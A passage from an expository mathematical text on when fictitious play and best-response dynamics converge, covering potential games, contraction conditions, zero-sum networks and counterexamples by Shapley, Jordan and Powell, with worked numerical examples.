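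In the interior of the region, the proof generalizes the inertia argument just described, but the boundary requires a counting argument. If the record converged to a boundary point, player 1 would have to keep playing every row at a steady rate, so each row would need to regain the lead repeatedly. But player 2's occasional departures from the equilibrium column never favour all rows equally, so the worst-placed row falls further behind in proportion to the number of departures. It could catch up in time only if the number of departures grew faster than the number of rounds, which is impossible.

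These conditions are sufficient, and Moon does not claim they are necessary. He gives a game whose equilibria form a line segment, which has zero area, inside a triangle of strategies. Some simulated runs appear to settle at the segment's midpoint and others drift along it, and he leaves open whether play converges in this game. Ties alone can also prevent convergence. If two rows are identical, play converges when ties are broken by always picking the first row or by tossing a fair coin. But Moon constructs a tie-breaking rule, based only on the current frequencies, under which the second row's share returns to both ½ and ⅔ infinitely often.

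Moon's theorem covers finite tables, but his example is also a game with continuous decisions if player 1 chooses the number $p$ from 0 to 1 and player 2 chooses a vector of three probabilities. The payoff is linear in each decision and the feasible sets are convex, so Hofbauer and Sorin's theorem applies, and the averages approach the equilibrium set while the average of $p$ keeps swinging. A rule that waits for the averages to stop moving would therefore never end the computation. Exploitability still tends to zero, so anyone who knows the payoffs can stop once it is small enough and report the current averages. A player who sees only which option has performed best so far cannot compute exploitability, and Moon leaves open what such a player could observe instead.

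## Proofs of convergence for three or more players

The two-player proofs worked because one player's gain was the other's loss, so the payoffs at the two new replies cancelled. They generally do not cancel with three or more players. A proof can rely instead on a single function that every player's reply increases, on players who react only weakly to each other, or on a game that splits into two-player contests. Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2018) point out in *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games* that most research on learning in games concerns finite lists of options, and several of the theorems below began with finite games. In all the theorems below, each player's feasible set is fixed, whatever the others decide.

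### Games with a common potential

In a *potential game*, one function of all the players' decisions captures every player's incentives. Whenever one player alone changes decision, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as the function, which is called the *potential*. The three-firm game, extended to any number of firms, has the potential

$$P(q)=120\sum_i q_i-\sum_i q_i^2-\sum_{i<j}q_iq_j .$$

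The slope of $P$ in $q_i$ is $120-2q_i-S_i$, which is also the slope of firm $i$'s profit. With the other firms' outputs held fixed, a firm that maximizes its own profit therefore also maximizes $P$. $P$ differs from the firms' total profit, which with three firms is highest when each produces 20, while $P$ is highest at the equilibrium, where each produces 30.

*Fictitious play property for games with identical interests* (Monderer and Shapley, 1996) proved that fictitious play converges to the set of equilibria in every finite game with identical interests, for any number of players. A game has identical interests if the best responses to every mixed strategy of the other players are the same as in some game that pays all players equally. This includes every potential game, because we can pay each player the potential $P$ without changing any best response. It also includes every *weighted*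 potential game, in which each player's gain from changing their own action is a fixed positive multiple of the change in $P$.

The theorem shows that the players' records converge, but the players may earn much less than those records suggest. Suppose a match in Berger's matching game pays each player 1 and a mismatch pays 0. If the two players start mismatched and then swap options, each record is half and half, so both are indifferent. If they break every such tie by swapping back, they mismatch in every round. Their records converge to an equilibrium in which both toss a coin and expect to earn ½, but the players never earn anything. This outcome is unusual, at least in continuous time. *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017) shows that, in almost every finite potential game and from almost every start, the continuous-time version reaches an equilibrium without randomization.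 The theorem also doesn't bound the number of rounds needed, and *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) proves that this number can be exponential.

Berger's short proof for two alternating players, in which every switch raises the potential, needs only an ordinal potential. Berger notes that, among two-player games with at least two rows and three columns, ordinal potential games contain an open set, while weighted potential games have measure zero. Even a tiny random disturbance of the payoffs therefore almost always destroys a weighted potential. However, *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that fictitious play in a finite game close to a potential game ends up near an equilibrium.

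Berger's proof does not extend directly to three players, because it relies on successive records differing only by the opponent's latest move. When a player keeps independent records of two opponents, the expected payoff depends on the product of those records, so its change from one round to the next also depends on the opponents' older moves. With two players and continuous decisions, the same argument still proves that the potential of their latest decisions never falls, provided they alternate and reply to the whole record. But the potential may rise by smaller and smaller amounts, so the argument no longer proves that the players stop switching.

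### A potential over a continuous range

In *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (2005), Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin treat averaged-decision fictitious play with continuous decisions and any number of players. They assume that every feasible set is compact and convex, and that the potential is smooth and concave in each player's own decision. The potential need not be concave in all the decisions together.

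As in the two-player proof, begin in continuous time and let every player's average move toward a best response $b_i$ to the others' averages, so that $\dot x_i=b_i-x_i$. By the chain rule, the potential changes at the rate

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=\sum_i\nabla_iP(x)\cdot(b_i-x_i)\;\ge\;\sum_i\big[P(b_i,x_{-i})-P(x)\big]=E(x)\ge 0 .$$

The first inequality is the tangent-line bound for concave functions from the two-player proof. The sum on its right is the total of what each player would gain by switching to a best response, which is the exploitability $E(x)$. The potential therefore rises at a rate of at least $E(x)$. Because the potential is continuous on a compact set, it is bounded above, so exploitability tends to zero.

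The inequality applies only at an instant, and a longer move can undo the gain in $P$. If only one player moves, $P$ is concave along the move, so going any part of the way toward a best response cannot lower it. If all players move at once, their combined move can lower $P$. If the three firms start at zero, where each firm's best response is 60, and each goes a fraction $\lambda$ of the way, then $P=21{,}600\,\lambda(1-\lambda)$. Every partial move raises the potential, which reaches its maximum of 5,400 at the halfway point. The full move brings $P$ back to zero, consistent with the endless cycle between 0 and 60. With four firms, $P=28{,}800\lambda-36{,}000\lambda^2$, so any move of more than 80 per cent of the way lowers the potential.

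In discrete rounds the averages move a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the way, and we need to know that the overshooting does not add up. Suppose that the slope of $P$ changes by at most $K$ times the distance moved, and let $D$ be the greatest distance between two points of the combined feasible set. Then

$$P(\bar x^{t+1})\ \ge\ P(\bar x^{t})+\frac{E(\bar x^t)}{t+1}-\frac{KD^2}{2(t+1)^2}.$$

The last terms have a finite sum because the series $1/(t+1)^2$ converges. $P$ is bounded, so the sum of $E(\bar x^t)/(t+1)$ is finite too. The series $1/(t+1)$ diverges, so $E$ cannot stay above any positive level forever. It also cannot keep returning to such a level, because $E$ changes by at most a constant times $1/(t+1)$ in one round, and each return would therefore add at least a fixed amount to the finite sum of $E(\bar x^t)/(t+1)$. Exploitability therefore tends to zero in discrete rounds as well.

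Benaïm and colleagues prove the discrete result under a different condition, and their proof also covers weights that shrink more slowly than $1/(t+1)$ and random errors that average out. They require that the potential's values at equilibria contain no interval. The averages then approach a connected set of equilibria on which the potential is constant. The requirement holds if the potential has enough derivatives and each feasible set has at most countably many faces, such as corners, edges and sides. Capacity limits and budgets give sets with finitely many faces. A disc has uncountably many, because each point on its rim is a face.

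The potential of the firms' game is concave in each firm's output, so averaged replies converge to equilibrium from any starting point, for any number of firms. With linear demand, a firm's best reply to the full distribution of its rivals' past outputs is the same as its best reply to their mean, so fictitious play based on the full distribution also converges.

The equilibrium that the averages reach need not maximize the potential. Suppose two players choose numbers between −1 and 1 and both receive $xy$. If they start at 1 and −1, they reply with −1 and 1, and their averages become $(0,0)$. This is an equilibrium because every decision earns 0 against 0, but both players would earn 1 at $(1,1)$. Such a point is unstable. Faure and Roth (2009), in *Stochastic approximations of set-valued dynamical systems*, show that an isolated connected set of local maximizers of the potential attracts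 the continuous-time motion from nearby. They also prove that a randomized run that can reach the surrounding region converges to that set with positive probability.

### Taking turns without averaging

In sequential best response, each player in turn maximizes the potential over their own decision, so the potential never falls. This does not by itself guarantee an equilibrium, but with two players, every limit point is an equilibrium if the feasible sets are compact and $P$ is continuous. Under these conditions, the potential converges to some limit $P^*$. Let $(x^*,y^*)$ be a limit point of the pairs $(x^k,y^k)$, where $y^k$ is a best response to $x^k$. By continuity, $y^*$ is a best response to $x^*$. Player 1's next move raises the potential to the highest value available against $y^k$, and these values also tend to $P^*$. So $P^*$ is the highest value available against $y^*$, and since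 $P(x^*,y^*)=P^*$, $x^*$ is a best response to $y^*$.

With a third player, this argument fails if best responses are not unique. By the time player 2 moves, player 1 may have switched to a different decision that is equally good against the others' old ones, and player 2 replies to that. If each player always has exactly one best response, as when $P$ is strictly concave in each player's own decision, player 1's new decision must approach $x^*$, and the same reasoning applies to each of the other players in turn. Every point that the run keeps approaching is then an equilibrium, for any number of players. The British mathematician Michael Powell devised a three-player potential game, discussed among the counterexamples, in which the players' decisions cycle when they reply in turn.

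If the potential $P$ is smooth and concave in all decisions together and the feasible sets are convex, the equilibria are exactly the points that maximize $P$. At an equilibrium no player can raise $P$ alone, so the slope of $P$ is not positive in any feasible direction, and since $P$ is concave, the point is a maximum. Without smoothness, play can stay at an equilibrium that does not maximize $P$. For example, suppose two players choose numbers from 0 to 1 and the potential is the concave function $x+y-3|x-y|$. Its maximum is at $(1,1)$, but each player's best response is to match the other, so play that starts at $(0.2,0.2)$ stays there.

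If $P$ is smooth and strictly concave in all decisions together, its only maximizer is also the only equilibrium, and the whole run converges to it. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, prove that play converges when players reply in turn, under the slightly stronger condition that $P$ curves downward in every direction at no less than some fixed positive rate.

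### Players who react weakly to each other

A potential requires the players' incentives to fit together exactly. The second route makes no such demand, but it limits how strongly players react. A map $T$ is a *contraction* if there is a constant $L<1$ such that

$$\|T(x)-T(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y .$$

If the map that sends the players' decisions to their best responses is a contraction with constant $L < 1$, it has exactly one fixed point, which is the only equilibrium. If all players repeatedly best-respond at the same time, each round reduces the distance to this equilibrium to at most $L$ times its previous value.

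Whether this holds depends on two quantities for each player. Let $\alpha_i$ be the slowest rate at which player $i$'s marginal payoff falls as that player's own decision increases, and let $\beta_{ij}$ be the most that a unit change in player $j$'s decision can shift that marginal payoff. If player $j$ moves by a distance $d$, player $i$'s marginal payoff shifts by at most $\beta_{ij}d$, and player $i$ needs to move by at most $\beta_{ij}d/\alpha_i$ to correct it. A fixed upper or lower limit can only cut the move short. The best responses to $x$ and $y$ therefore satisfy

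$$\|b_i(x)-b_i(y)\|\le\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\beta_{ij}}{\alpha_i}\,\|x_j-y_j\| .$$

If the ratios $\beta_{ij}/\alpha_i$ add up to less than 1 for every player, the largest distance between corresponding decisions shrinks in each round. More generally, it is enough that every eigenvalue of the matrix of these ratios has absolute value less than 1, because we can then rescale each player's distance so that the largest rescaled distance shrinks.

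The literature often states this condition by requiring a different matrix, with $\alpha_i$ on the diagonal and $-\beta_{ij}$ elsewhere, to be a *P-matrix*. This means that every square block made from the same rows and columns has a positive determinant. *Existence of Solutions for Non-monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games* (2025) restates the result that a game satisfying this condition has a unique equilibrium. *Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games* (2012) proves that the best responses then form a contraction, and that play converges even when the players reply asynchronously, each on their own schedule. Play also converges when the players take turns. *Optimal Linear Precoding Strategies for Wideband Non-Cooperative Systems based on Game Theory* (2007), which concerns interfering transmitters, relies on a theorem that sequential replies converge whenever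 the best-response map contracts in this sense.

Every procedure defined so far converges in games that satisfy the contraction condition. In averaged-decision play, if the replies' distance from equilibrium is at most $L$ times that of the averages, then each round multiplies the averages' distance by at most $1-(1-L)/(t+1)$, and the product of these factors tends to zero. Distributional play converges because a player who responds to the whole record faces an average of marginal payoffs, so the bound above holds with the average distance of the recorded decisions from equilibrium in place of the distance of a single decision.

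With only two players who take turns, a weaker condition is enough for convergence: only the composed map "reply to the reply", which player 1's decisions follow, has to contract. Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2018), in *An Adjustment Process-based Algorithm with Error Bounds for Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*, bound this map's stretching factor by the product of the two players' own factors, so one player's factor may exceed 1 if the other's is small enough. Their example of an expanding map has payoffs $-x^2+4xy$ and $-y^2+6xy$, where the decisions can be any real numbers. The best responses are $x=2y$ and $y=3x$, so each full turn multiplies $x$ by 6, and the decisions diverge from the only equilibrium, $(0,0)$. The averages diverge as well. For such maps, Caruso and colleagues obtain convergence by moving a little in the direction opposite to the composed reply. In this game, replacing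 $x$ with $1.15x-0.15(6x)=0.25x$ at each turn leads to the equilibrium.

Arefizadeh, Etesami and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Dynamics in Games*, consider a reply map that differs by at most $\delta$ from a contraction with factor $L$. If play remains in a bounded region, it eventually stays within about $\delta/(1-L)$ of the contraction's fixed point. For example, if $L$ is 0.5 and the replies are off by up to one unit, the final error is at most about two units.

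### Many firms with linear demand

The firms' game shows how far apart the two conditions can be. Let $n$ firms reply simultaneously to each other's latest outputs, and let $e_i$ be the difference between firm $i$'s output and its equilibrium output. Until some output hits a limit, the next round gives

$$e_i'=-\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}e_j .$$

The difference between two firms' errors is halved in each round, so the best-response map has the eigenvalue $\tfrac12$ for every change in outputs that leaves the total fixed. The error in total output is multiplied by $-(n-1)/2$, which is the remaining eigenvalue. The differences between firms' outputs therefore converge, and only the error in the total can persist or grow. Any linear demand curve gives the same eigenvalues if unit costs are constant, because a firm always cuts its output by half of its rivals' increase.

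| Number of firms | Equilibrium output of each | Factor on the error in the total per round | Safe moves toward the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | −0.5 | the whole way |
| 3 | 30 | −1 | any part short of the whole |
| 4 | 24 | −1.5 | less than 80 per cent |
| 10 | 10.9 | −4.5 | less than 36 per cent |

When firms all reply at once to their rivals' latest choices, rather than to an average of past choices, play converges from every starting point only if there are two firms. R. D. Theocharis published this result in 1960, and Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) summarize it as stability for two firms, oscillation for three and instability for more. The Swedish economist Tord Palander had already made the argument in the 1930s.

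The last column of the table follows from the same eigenvalues. If each firm moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its best reply, the error in the total is multiplied by $1-\lambda(n+1)/2$, which lies between −1 and 1 when $\lambda$ is below $4/(n+1)$. In averaged play this fraction shrinks toward zero, so it eventually falls below the threshold for any number of firms. With ten firms starting at zero, each firm's average goes 0, 30, 20, 15, 12, 11 and 10.93. It overshoots on the first reply and then approaches the equilibrium of 10.91.

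Turn-taking replies converge without any averaging, and again for any $n$. Writing $Q$ for total output, we can rearrange the potential as

$$P(q)=120Q-\tfrac12Q^2-\tfrac12\sum_i q_i^2 ,$$

which is smooth and strictly concave. The argument for strictly concave potentials therefore applies, and capacity limits do not affect it. Ten firms that reply simultaneously from zero jump between 0 and 60 forever, and the same ten firms reach the equilibrium if they take turns.

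Parise and Ozdaglar explain this gap for games on networks, where a matrix $G$ lists how strongly each player's decision influences each other player. Their first condition guarantees that simultaneous replies converge if each player's own curvature exceeds the norm of $G$, the largest factor by which $G$ can stretch a vector. If every player influences every other with strength 1, the norm is $n-1$. The curvature in the firms' game is 2, so the condition is $2>n-1$, which holds only with two firms. Their other condition, for symmetric $G$, replaces the norm with the absolute value of the smallest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is −1 in this network for every $n$, so the condition becomes $2>1$. Together with some further assumptions, this condition guarantees a unique equilibrium and convergence in continuous time when players' decisions substitute for each other, but Parise and Ozdaglar give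 an example in which simultaneous replies still fail to converge.

Adding players does not by itself make convergence harder to prove. For example, if one trend-setter influences everyone else and nobody influences the trend-setter, each player responds to at most one other. A contraction condition based on the influence each player receives is then the same for five players as for five thousand.

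### Networks of two-player games

The third kind of proof keeps the zero-sum property but requires more structure. *Fictitious Play in Networks* (Ewerhart and Valkanova, 2019) studies networks in which each link between two players is a finite two-player game. Each player chooses one overall option, which may combine a separate move for each neighbour, and receives the sum of the payoffs from all their links. Limited resources can tie these moves together, as when a country has to divide its planes among several borders. The paper proves that fictitious play converges to the set of equilibria if all the players' payoffs always add up to zero, even if the individual links are not zero-sum.

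Their proof generalizes the two-player argument, and we can follow it with the exploitability $E$. Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s record, treated as a mixed strategy, and $b_i$ the best response toward which it is moving. Since the payoffs at $x$ add up to zero, $E(x)$ is just the sum of the players' best-response payoffs, $\sum_i u_i(b_i,x_{-i})$. As before, small adjustments of a best response have no first-order effect, so we only need to follow the change in the others' records. Each link's payoff $u_{ij}$ is linear in the neighbour's record, so

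$$\frac{dE}{dt}=\sum_i\sum_{j}\big[u_{ij}(b_i,b_j)-u_{ij}(b_i,x_j)\big]=\sum_iu_i(b)-E=-E .$$

The sum $\sum_i u_i(b)$ is the total payoff when everyone plays a best response, so it is zero in a zero-sum network. Exploitability therefore decays as it does with two players. Because the bound is the same for every starting point, Ewerhart and Valkanova can extend the result to discrete rounds using Hofbauer and Sorin's approximation. This generalizes Robinson's theorem to zero-sum networks of any size.

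The calculation also works for averaged decisions from a continuous range if the payoffs are smooth and add up to zero, and each payoff is concave in the player's own decision and convex in the other players' decisions taken together. The equality above then becomes "at most", and the conclusion still holds. For example, three players sit in a circle and choose numbers from −1 to 1. Each wants to be close to the next player and far from the previous one, with the payoff $x_i(x_{i+1}-x_{i-1})$. The payoffs add up to zero, and every point where all three numbers are equal is an equilibrium. Exploitability is twice the gap between the highest and lowest numbers, so it is 4 if the averages are 1, 0 and −1. The first player then stays at 1, the second moves toward −1 and the third toward 1. The lowest number rises at a rate of 2, so exploitability falls at a rate of 4, as the formula requires.

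Without the network structure, the zero-sum property does not guarantee convergence once there are three players. Ewerhart and Valkanova show this with an example in which the first two players have three options each and play a type of game that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1964, where fictitious play cycles. The third player has a single option and receives whatever makes the payoffs add up to zero, so the first two cycle just as they would alone. We can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game in this way. The proof fails here because the third player's payoff contains products of the first two players' probabilities. This payoff is linear in each opponent's record separately, but it is not a sum of payoffs from separate links with the two opponents.

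Some networks that are not zero-sum can be converted into zero-sum networks with the same best responses. In a *conflict*, two players compete for a prize, each pays for their own effort, and their chances of winning add up to one. We can add each player's spending to the opponent's payoff without changing any best response, because the opponent cannot influence that spending. If both players value the prize equally, subtracting a fixed amount then makes the payoffs add up to zero. Fictitious play therefore converges in every network of such conflicts.

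If opponents value the prize differently, we can rescale one player's payoffs to make the values match, but we must then rescale all of that player's conflicts by the same factor. In a network without loops, we can choose the factors one player at a time, working outward from any player. In a loop, the factor we need when we return to the first player may differ from the one we started with. Ewerhart and Valkanova give an example with three players in a triangle, who each choose high or low effort. With their payoffs, a player prefers high effort exactly when the previous player's frequency of high effort is more than twice the next player's. The only equilibrium is low effort by everyone, but the frequencies can cycle forever around a triangle with corners $(\tfrac27,\tfrac47,\tfrac17)$, $(\tfrac17,\tfrac27,\tfrac47)$ and $(\tfrac47,\tfrac17,\tfrac27)$, in that order.

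In a network game, too, if every link has an exact potential, the sum of these potentials is a potential for the whole game, and Monderer and Shapley's theorem applies. If the links have only weighted potentials, these can be rescaled so that their sum is a weighted potential for the whole game, provided the network has no loops. Ewerhart and Valkanova construct a triangle of weighted potential games in which the only equilibrium has each player choose between two actions with equal probability, and continuous-time fictitious play can cycle around this equilibrium forever.

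## Counterexamples in which each player's limits are fixed

Outside the classes of games in the theorems above, fictitious play can fail to converge even when the game is small and the payoffs are simple. The oldest example is the two-player game that Ewerhart and Valkanova extended to three players. Shapley showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) that the players' records in this game circle the equilibrium forever.

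### Shapley's three-by-three game

Two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 earns 1 if the numbers match and nothing otherwise. Player 2 earns 1 by choosing 3 against 1, 2 against 3, or 1 against 2, and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability one third and earn one third on average.

Suppose both players start with 1, reply simultaneously to each other's record of past choices, and keep their current number when there is a tie. Player 2 soon switches to 3, because 3 beats a record full of 1s. Once player 2 has chosen 3 often enough, player 1 also switches to 3, and player 2 then switches to 2. Play cycles through six pairs of numbers.

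| Numbers chosen (player 1, player 2) | Rounds in first lap | Rounds in second lap | Player 1's shares of 1, 2 and 3 after the second-lap run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 29 | 0.43, 0.42, 0.15 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 44 | 0.64, 0.26, 0.09 |
| 3, 3 | 4 | 66 | 0.41, 0.17, 0.42 |
| 3, 2 | 7 | 98 | 0.27, 0.11, 0.62 |
| 2, 2 | 12 | 145 | 0.18, 0.41, 0.41 |
| 2, 1 | 19 | 214 | 0.12, 0.61, 0.27 |

The 44 rounds of the pair 1, 3 show why the runs lengthen. Player 1's score for a number is how often player 2 has chosen it. When player 1 last moved from 3 to 2, the scores of those two numbers were almost equal. Number 2 then gained 12 points during the run of 2, 2, and number 1 had to catch up with it. Number 1 gained another 29 during the run of 1, 1. Number 3 gained nothing in the meantime, so it has to make up both gains before player 1 switches to it. Each run is therefore as long as the previous run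 plus the run two before that, plus three rounds because a number must strictly overtake another.

The ratio of successive run lengths tends to $\theta\approx1.466$, which solves $\theta^3=\theta^2+1$, so each lap is about $\theta^6\approx9.9$ times as long as the one before. The latest run makes up about 32 per cent of the history, which is enough to keep the averages moving. Eventually, each number's share of a player's record swings between about 0.13 and 0.59.

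Shapley's proof covers a class of games whose payoffs have the same ranking but can differ in size. He shows that each run is at least a certain multiple of the length of the previous one, and that the product of the six multiples is greater than 1. The proof works for any tie-breaking rule and, with minor changes, for alternating moves and continuous time. Alternating moves therefore do not produce convergence here, although they do in Berger's matching game.

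### The same game with continuous decisions

Now let each player choose three non-negative numbers that sum to one, for example by dividing a budget among three markets. The payoffs are

$$u_1=x_1y_1+x_2y_2+x_3y_3,\qquad u_2=x_1y_3+x_2y_1+x_3y_2 .$$

Each feasible set is a triangle, which is closed, bounded and convex. Each payoff is smooth and linear in the player's own decision, and therefore concave. Unless there is a tie, a linear payoff is highest at a corner of the triangle, and the three corners correspond to choosing 1, 2 or 3 outright. The table above is therefore also a run of averaged-decision fictitious play, and its last column shows player 1's average decision. Distributional play gives the same replies, because each payoff is linear in the opponent's decision. Sequential best response also fails, because if it starts at a corner, it moves around the six pairs one step at a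 time and never stops.

The game meets every condition of Hofbauer and Sorin's theorem except that the payoffs are not opposed. Let $A$ and $B$ be the highest payoffs that players 1 and 2 can get against the other's average, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be their current best responses. The calculation from the zero-sum proof gives, in continuous time,

$$\frac{d}{dt}(A+B)=u_1(b_1,b_2)+u_2(b_1,b_2)-(A+B).$$

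The two payoffs at the new replies no longer sum to zero. In Shapley's cycle exactly one player earns 1 at each of the six pairs, so $A+B$ tends to 1. Since $A+B$ would be two thirds at the equilibrium, the averages cannot approach the equilibrium.

The players do better in the cycle than they would in equilibrium. Ostrovski and van Strien (2013), in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play*, prove that in continuous time each player's average earnings approach the highest payoff available against the opponent's average play, so neither could have earned noticeably more by choosing one number throughout. In Shapley's game the two players therefore earn 1 per round between them, instead of the two thirds they would earn in equilibrium, and each player's own average swings between about 0.41 and 0.59. The cycling makes fictitious play a poor method for computing an equilibrium here, but it is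 not evidence that the players' mistakes greatly reduce their earnings.

### How common such cycles are

Play can circle and still converge. In the zero-sum game $U=xy$, it also passes repeatedly through four corners. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, use the players' accumulated scores to explain why play converges here but not in Shapley's game. In continuous time, a lap of four corners returns the scores to their starting values, so every lap takes equally long and counts for less and less in the average. In Shapley's game, a lap of six corners multiplies the scores. Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that a cycle of more than four steps attracts nearby runs whenever the only profitable moves from its points lead along it. This condition depends on the ranking of the payoffs, so small changes in their sizes do not break the cycle.

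Sparrow, van Strien and Harris (2007), in *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games*, vary the payoffs more widely by adding a parameter $\beta$ between −1 and 1, with Shapley's game at $\beta=0$. When $\beta$ is zero or negative, play approaches a cycle from every starting point. At $\beta\approx0.618$ the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game and the averages converge. Between 0.618 and about 0.915 play becomes chaotic, and above about 0.915 it typically settles into a different six-step cycle, in which each player tries to stay one step ahead of the other. For $\beta$ between 0 and 0.618, the sequel, *Fictitious Play in 3×3 games* (2009), reports exceptional starting points from which play reaches the equilibrium. Ostrovski and van Strien mention a standing conjecture that a unique equilibrium in which players use all their options can be stable under fictitious play only if the game is equivalent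 to a zero-sum one.

Rock-paper-scissors becomes a counterexample if a loss subtracts more than a win adds. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −2, and both players start alike and reply simultaneously. *Discretized Best-Response Dynamics for the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Bednarik and Hofbauer, 2017) describes the resulting motion for a large population. The averages approach a triangle with the same corners as the one in Ewerhart and Valkanova's conflict network. *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation* (Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, 1995) introduced the name "Shapley polygons" for such cycles.

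In the standard zero-sum version, a fixed weight on the newest decision prevents convergence, as it did in the game $U=xy$. Bednarik and Hofbauer add that the runs end up in a band around the equilibrium. The distance from the equilibrium to the band's outer edge shrinks with the square root of the weight, so a weight 100 times smaller brings the edge only about 10 times closer.

Shapley thought that fictitious play can fail only in games with elements of both coordination and competition. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, found that it also fails in some coordination games. Players in those games learn to coordinate if they eventually forget past decisions and occasionally make small random departures.

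### Jordan's three-player game

With three players, two options each are enough. In a game that James Jordan published in 1993, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. With continuous decisions, each player chooses a number from −1 to 1, and the payoffs are

$$u_1=x_1x_2,\qquad u_2=x_2x_3,\qquad u_3=-x_3x_1 .$$

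The only equilibrium is $(0,0,0)$. If $x_1$ were positive, the third player would choose −1, the second would match it, and the first would then prefer a negative value. The same argument rules out a negative $x_1$, and if $x_1$ is zero, the other two must be zero too.

Starting at $(1,1,1)$, the third player moves to −1, then the second, then the first, and the three return to 1 in the same order. Both averaged-decision and distributional play go around these six corners of a cube, with a longer run at each successive corner. The third player switches when the sum of the first player's past decisions crosses zero. That sum then grows for two runs, while the first player stays at 1, and takes one more run to fall back to zero. Apart from rounding, each run is therefore as long as the previous two together, and the ratio between the lengths of successive runs tends to the golden ratio, about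 1.618. The averages swing between about −0.62 and 0.62.

Sequential best response also cycles in Jordan's game. As in Shapley's game, the players gain from failing to converge. At every corner of the cycle, two of the three players earn 1 and the third loses 1, for a total of 1, whereas in equilibrium each earns zero.

### Powell's game with a common cost

Shapley's and Jordan's games have no potential. Powell's game has one, yet players who take turns can still cycle. Powell (1973), in *On search directions for minimization algorithms*, was writing about minimizing a function by adjusting one variable at a time. Facchinei, Piccialli and Sciandrone (2011), in *Decomposition algorithms for generalized potential games*, turn a slight variant of his example into a game. Three players choose $u$, $v$ and $z$ from −10 to 10, and all of them pay the same cost:

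$$P=-uv-vz-uz+\sum_{t\in\{u,v,z\}}\big[(t-1)_+^2+(-t-1)_+^2\big],$$

where $(g)_+$ is the larger of $g$ and 0. The squared terms penalize decisions outside the range from −1 to 1. The cost is smooth and convex in each player's own decision, though not in all three together.

A player's best response depends only on the sum $s$ of the other two decisions. It is $1+s/2$ if $s$ is positive and $-1+s/2$ if $s$ is negative, capped at the limits of ±10. If $s$ is zero, every number from −1 to 1 is a best response.

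The starting point is $(-1-\varepsilon,\;1+\tfrac12\varepsilon,\;-1-\tfrac14\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is any positive number up to 8. With $\varepsilon=8$ the first six moves are as follows.

| Move | Player | Sum of the other two | Decisions $(u,v,z)$ after the move | Common cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (−9, 5, −3) | 117 |
| 1 | $u$ | 2 | (2, 5, −3) | 32 |
| 2 | $v$ | −1 | (2, −1.5, −3) | 9.75 |
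| 3 | $z$ | 0.5 | (2, −1.5, 1.25) | 3.69 |
| 4 | $u$ | −0.25 | (−1.125, −1.5, 1.25) | 1.92 |
| 5 | $v$ | 0.125 | (−1.125, 1.0625, 1.25) | 1.36 |
| 6 | $z$ | −0.0625 | (−1.125, 1.0625, −1.03125) | 1.15 |

The last point has the same form as the starting point, with $\varepsilon$ equal to 1/8 instead of 8. Every six moves therefore divide $\varepsilon$ by 64, and the run approaches the cycle

$$(1,1,-1)\to(1,-1,-1)\to(1,-1,1)\to(-1,-1,1)\to(-1,1,1)\to(-1,1,-1).$$

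None of the six points is an equilibrium. At $(1,1,-1)$ the third player could cut the common cost from 1 to −4 by moving to 2, and at every other point one player could make the same cut. But that player is never the next to move. Near $(1,1,-1)$ the second player moves next, faces a sum just below zero, and jumps to −1. By the third player's turn, the large gain is no longer available.

The cost falls at every move, but the total fall is finite, and the moves stay long because other choices give nearly the same cost as the best response. As $s$ approaches zero, a tiny change in $s$ moves the best response from near −1 to near 1. *Non-convergence and Cycling* notes that every point in the interval is a best response when $s=0$. *On the convergence of a class of algorithms using linearly independent search* (Bazaraa, Shetty and Goode, 1980) proves convergence for a class of methods that includes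 this one, provided the function has a single minimum along every line. Powell's cost fails this condition, and the earlier argument for potential games with a unique best response does not cover it either.

This cycle occurs only if the second player's starting distance beyond 1 is exactly twice the third player's distance beyond −1. If the second player starts at 5.1 instead of 5, the third player faces a small positive sum at the sixth move and stays positive. All three decisions then increase together and reach an equilibrium, $(10,10,10)$, in the eighth round. Powell gave other examples with the same cycling behaviour and smoother functions, so the problem is not confined to this formula.

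Averaged replies do not cycle from any start. The feasible sets are intervals and the cost is smooth and convex in each player's own decision, so the potential argument for averaged replies applies and exploitability tends to zero. Since the game has only three equilibria, $(0,0,0)$, $(10,10,10)$ and $(-10,-10,-10)$, the averages must converge to one of them. Distributional play gives the same replies, because a player's marginal cost depends on the other players' decisions only through their sum.

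Convergence can be slow. If all players reply simultaneously to averages from $(-9,5,-3)$, the averages become $(-3.5,-1,-3)$ after one round and then move toward the equilibrium $(-10,-10,-10)$. Each reply is, on average, only one unit beyond the current averages, and its weight in them keeps shrinking, so it takes about 1,700 rounds to come within one unit of the equilibrium. Another repair, used in regularized best response, is to keep replying to the latest decisions but penalize large moves.

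### A feasible set with a gap

Suppose a power plant must either be off or produce between 50 and 100 units. Its owner earns $(p-10)q$ from output $q$ at price $p$. A market operator who wants an output of 30 sets a price from 0 to 20 and receives $p(30-q)$, so the operator's best price is 20 when output is below 30 and 0 when it is above.

Sequential best response cycles. If the plant is off, the operator sets the price at 20, the owner produces 100, the operator cuts the price to 0, and the owner shuts down again. With averaged replies, the mean price tends to 10 and the mean output to 30, because adding terms to a player's objective that the player cannot influence makes the game zero-sum. But the plant cannot produce 30, and rounding to 50 or 0 does not give an equilibrium. At a price of 10, the operator could gain 200 by changing the price if the plant produced 50, and 300 if it were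 off.

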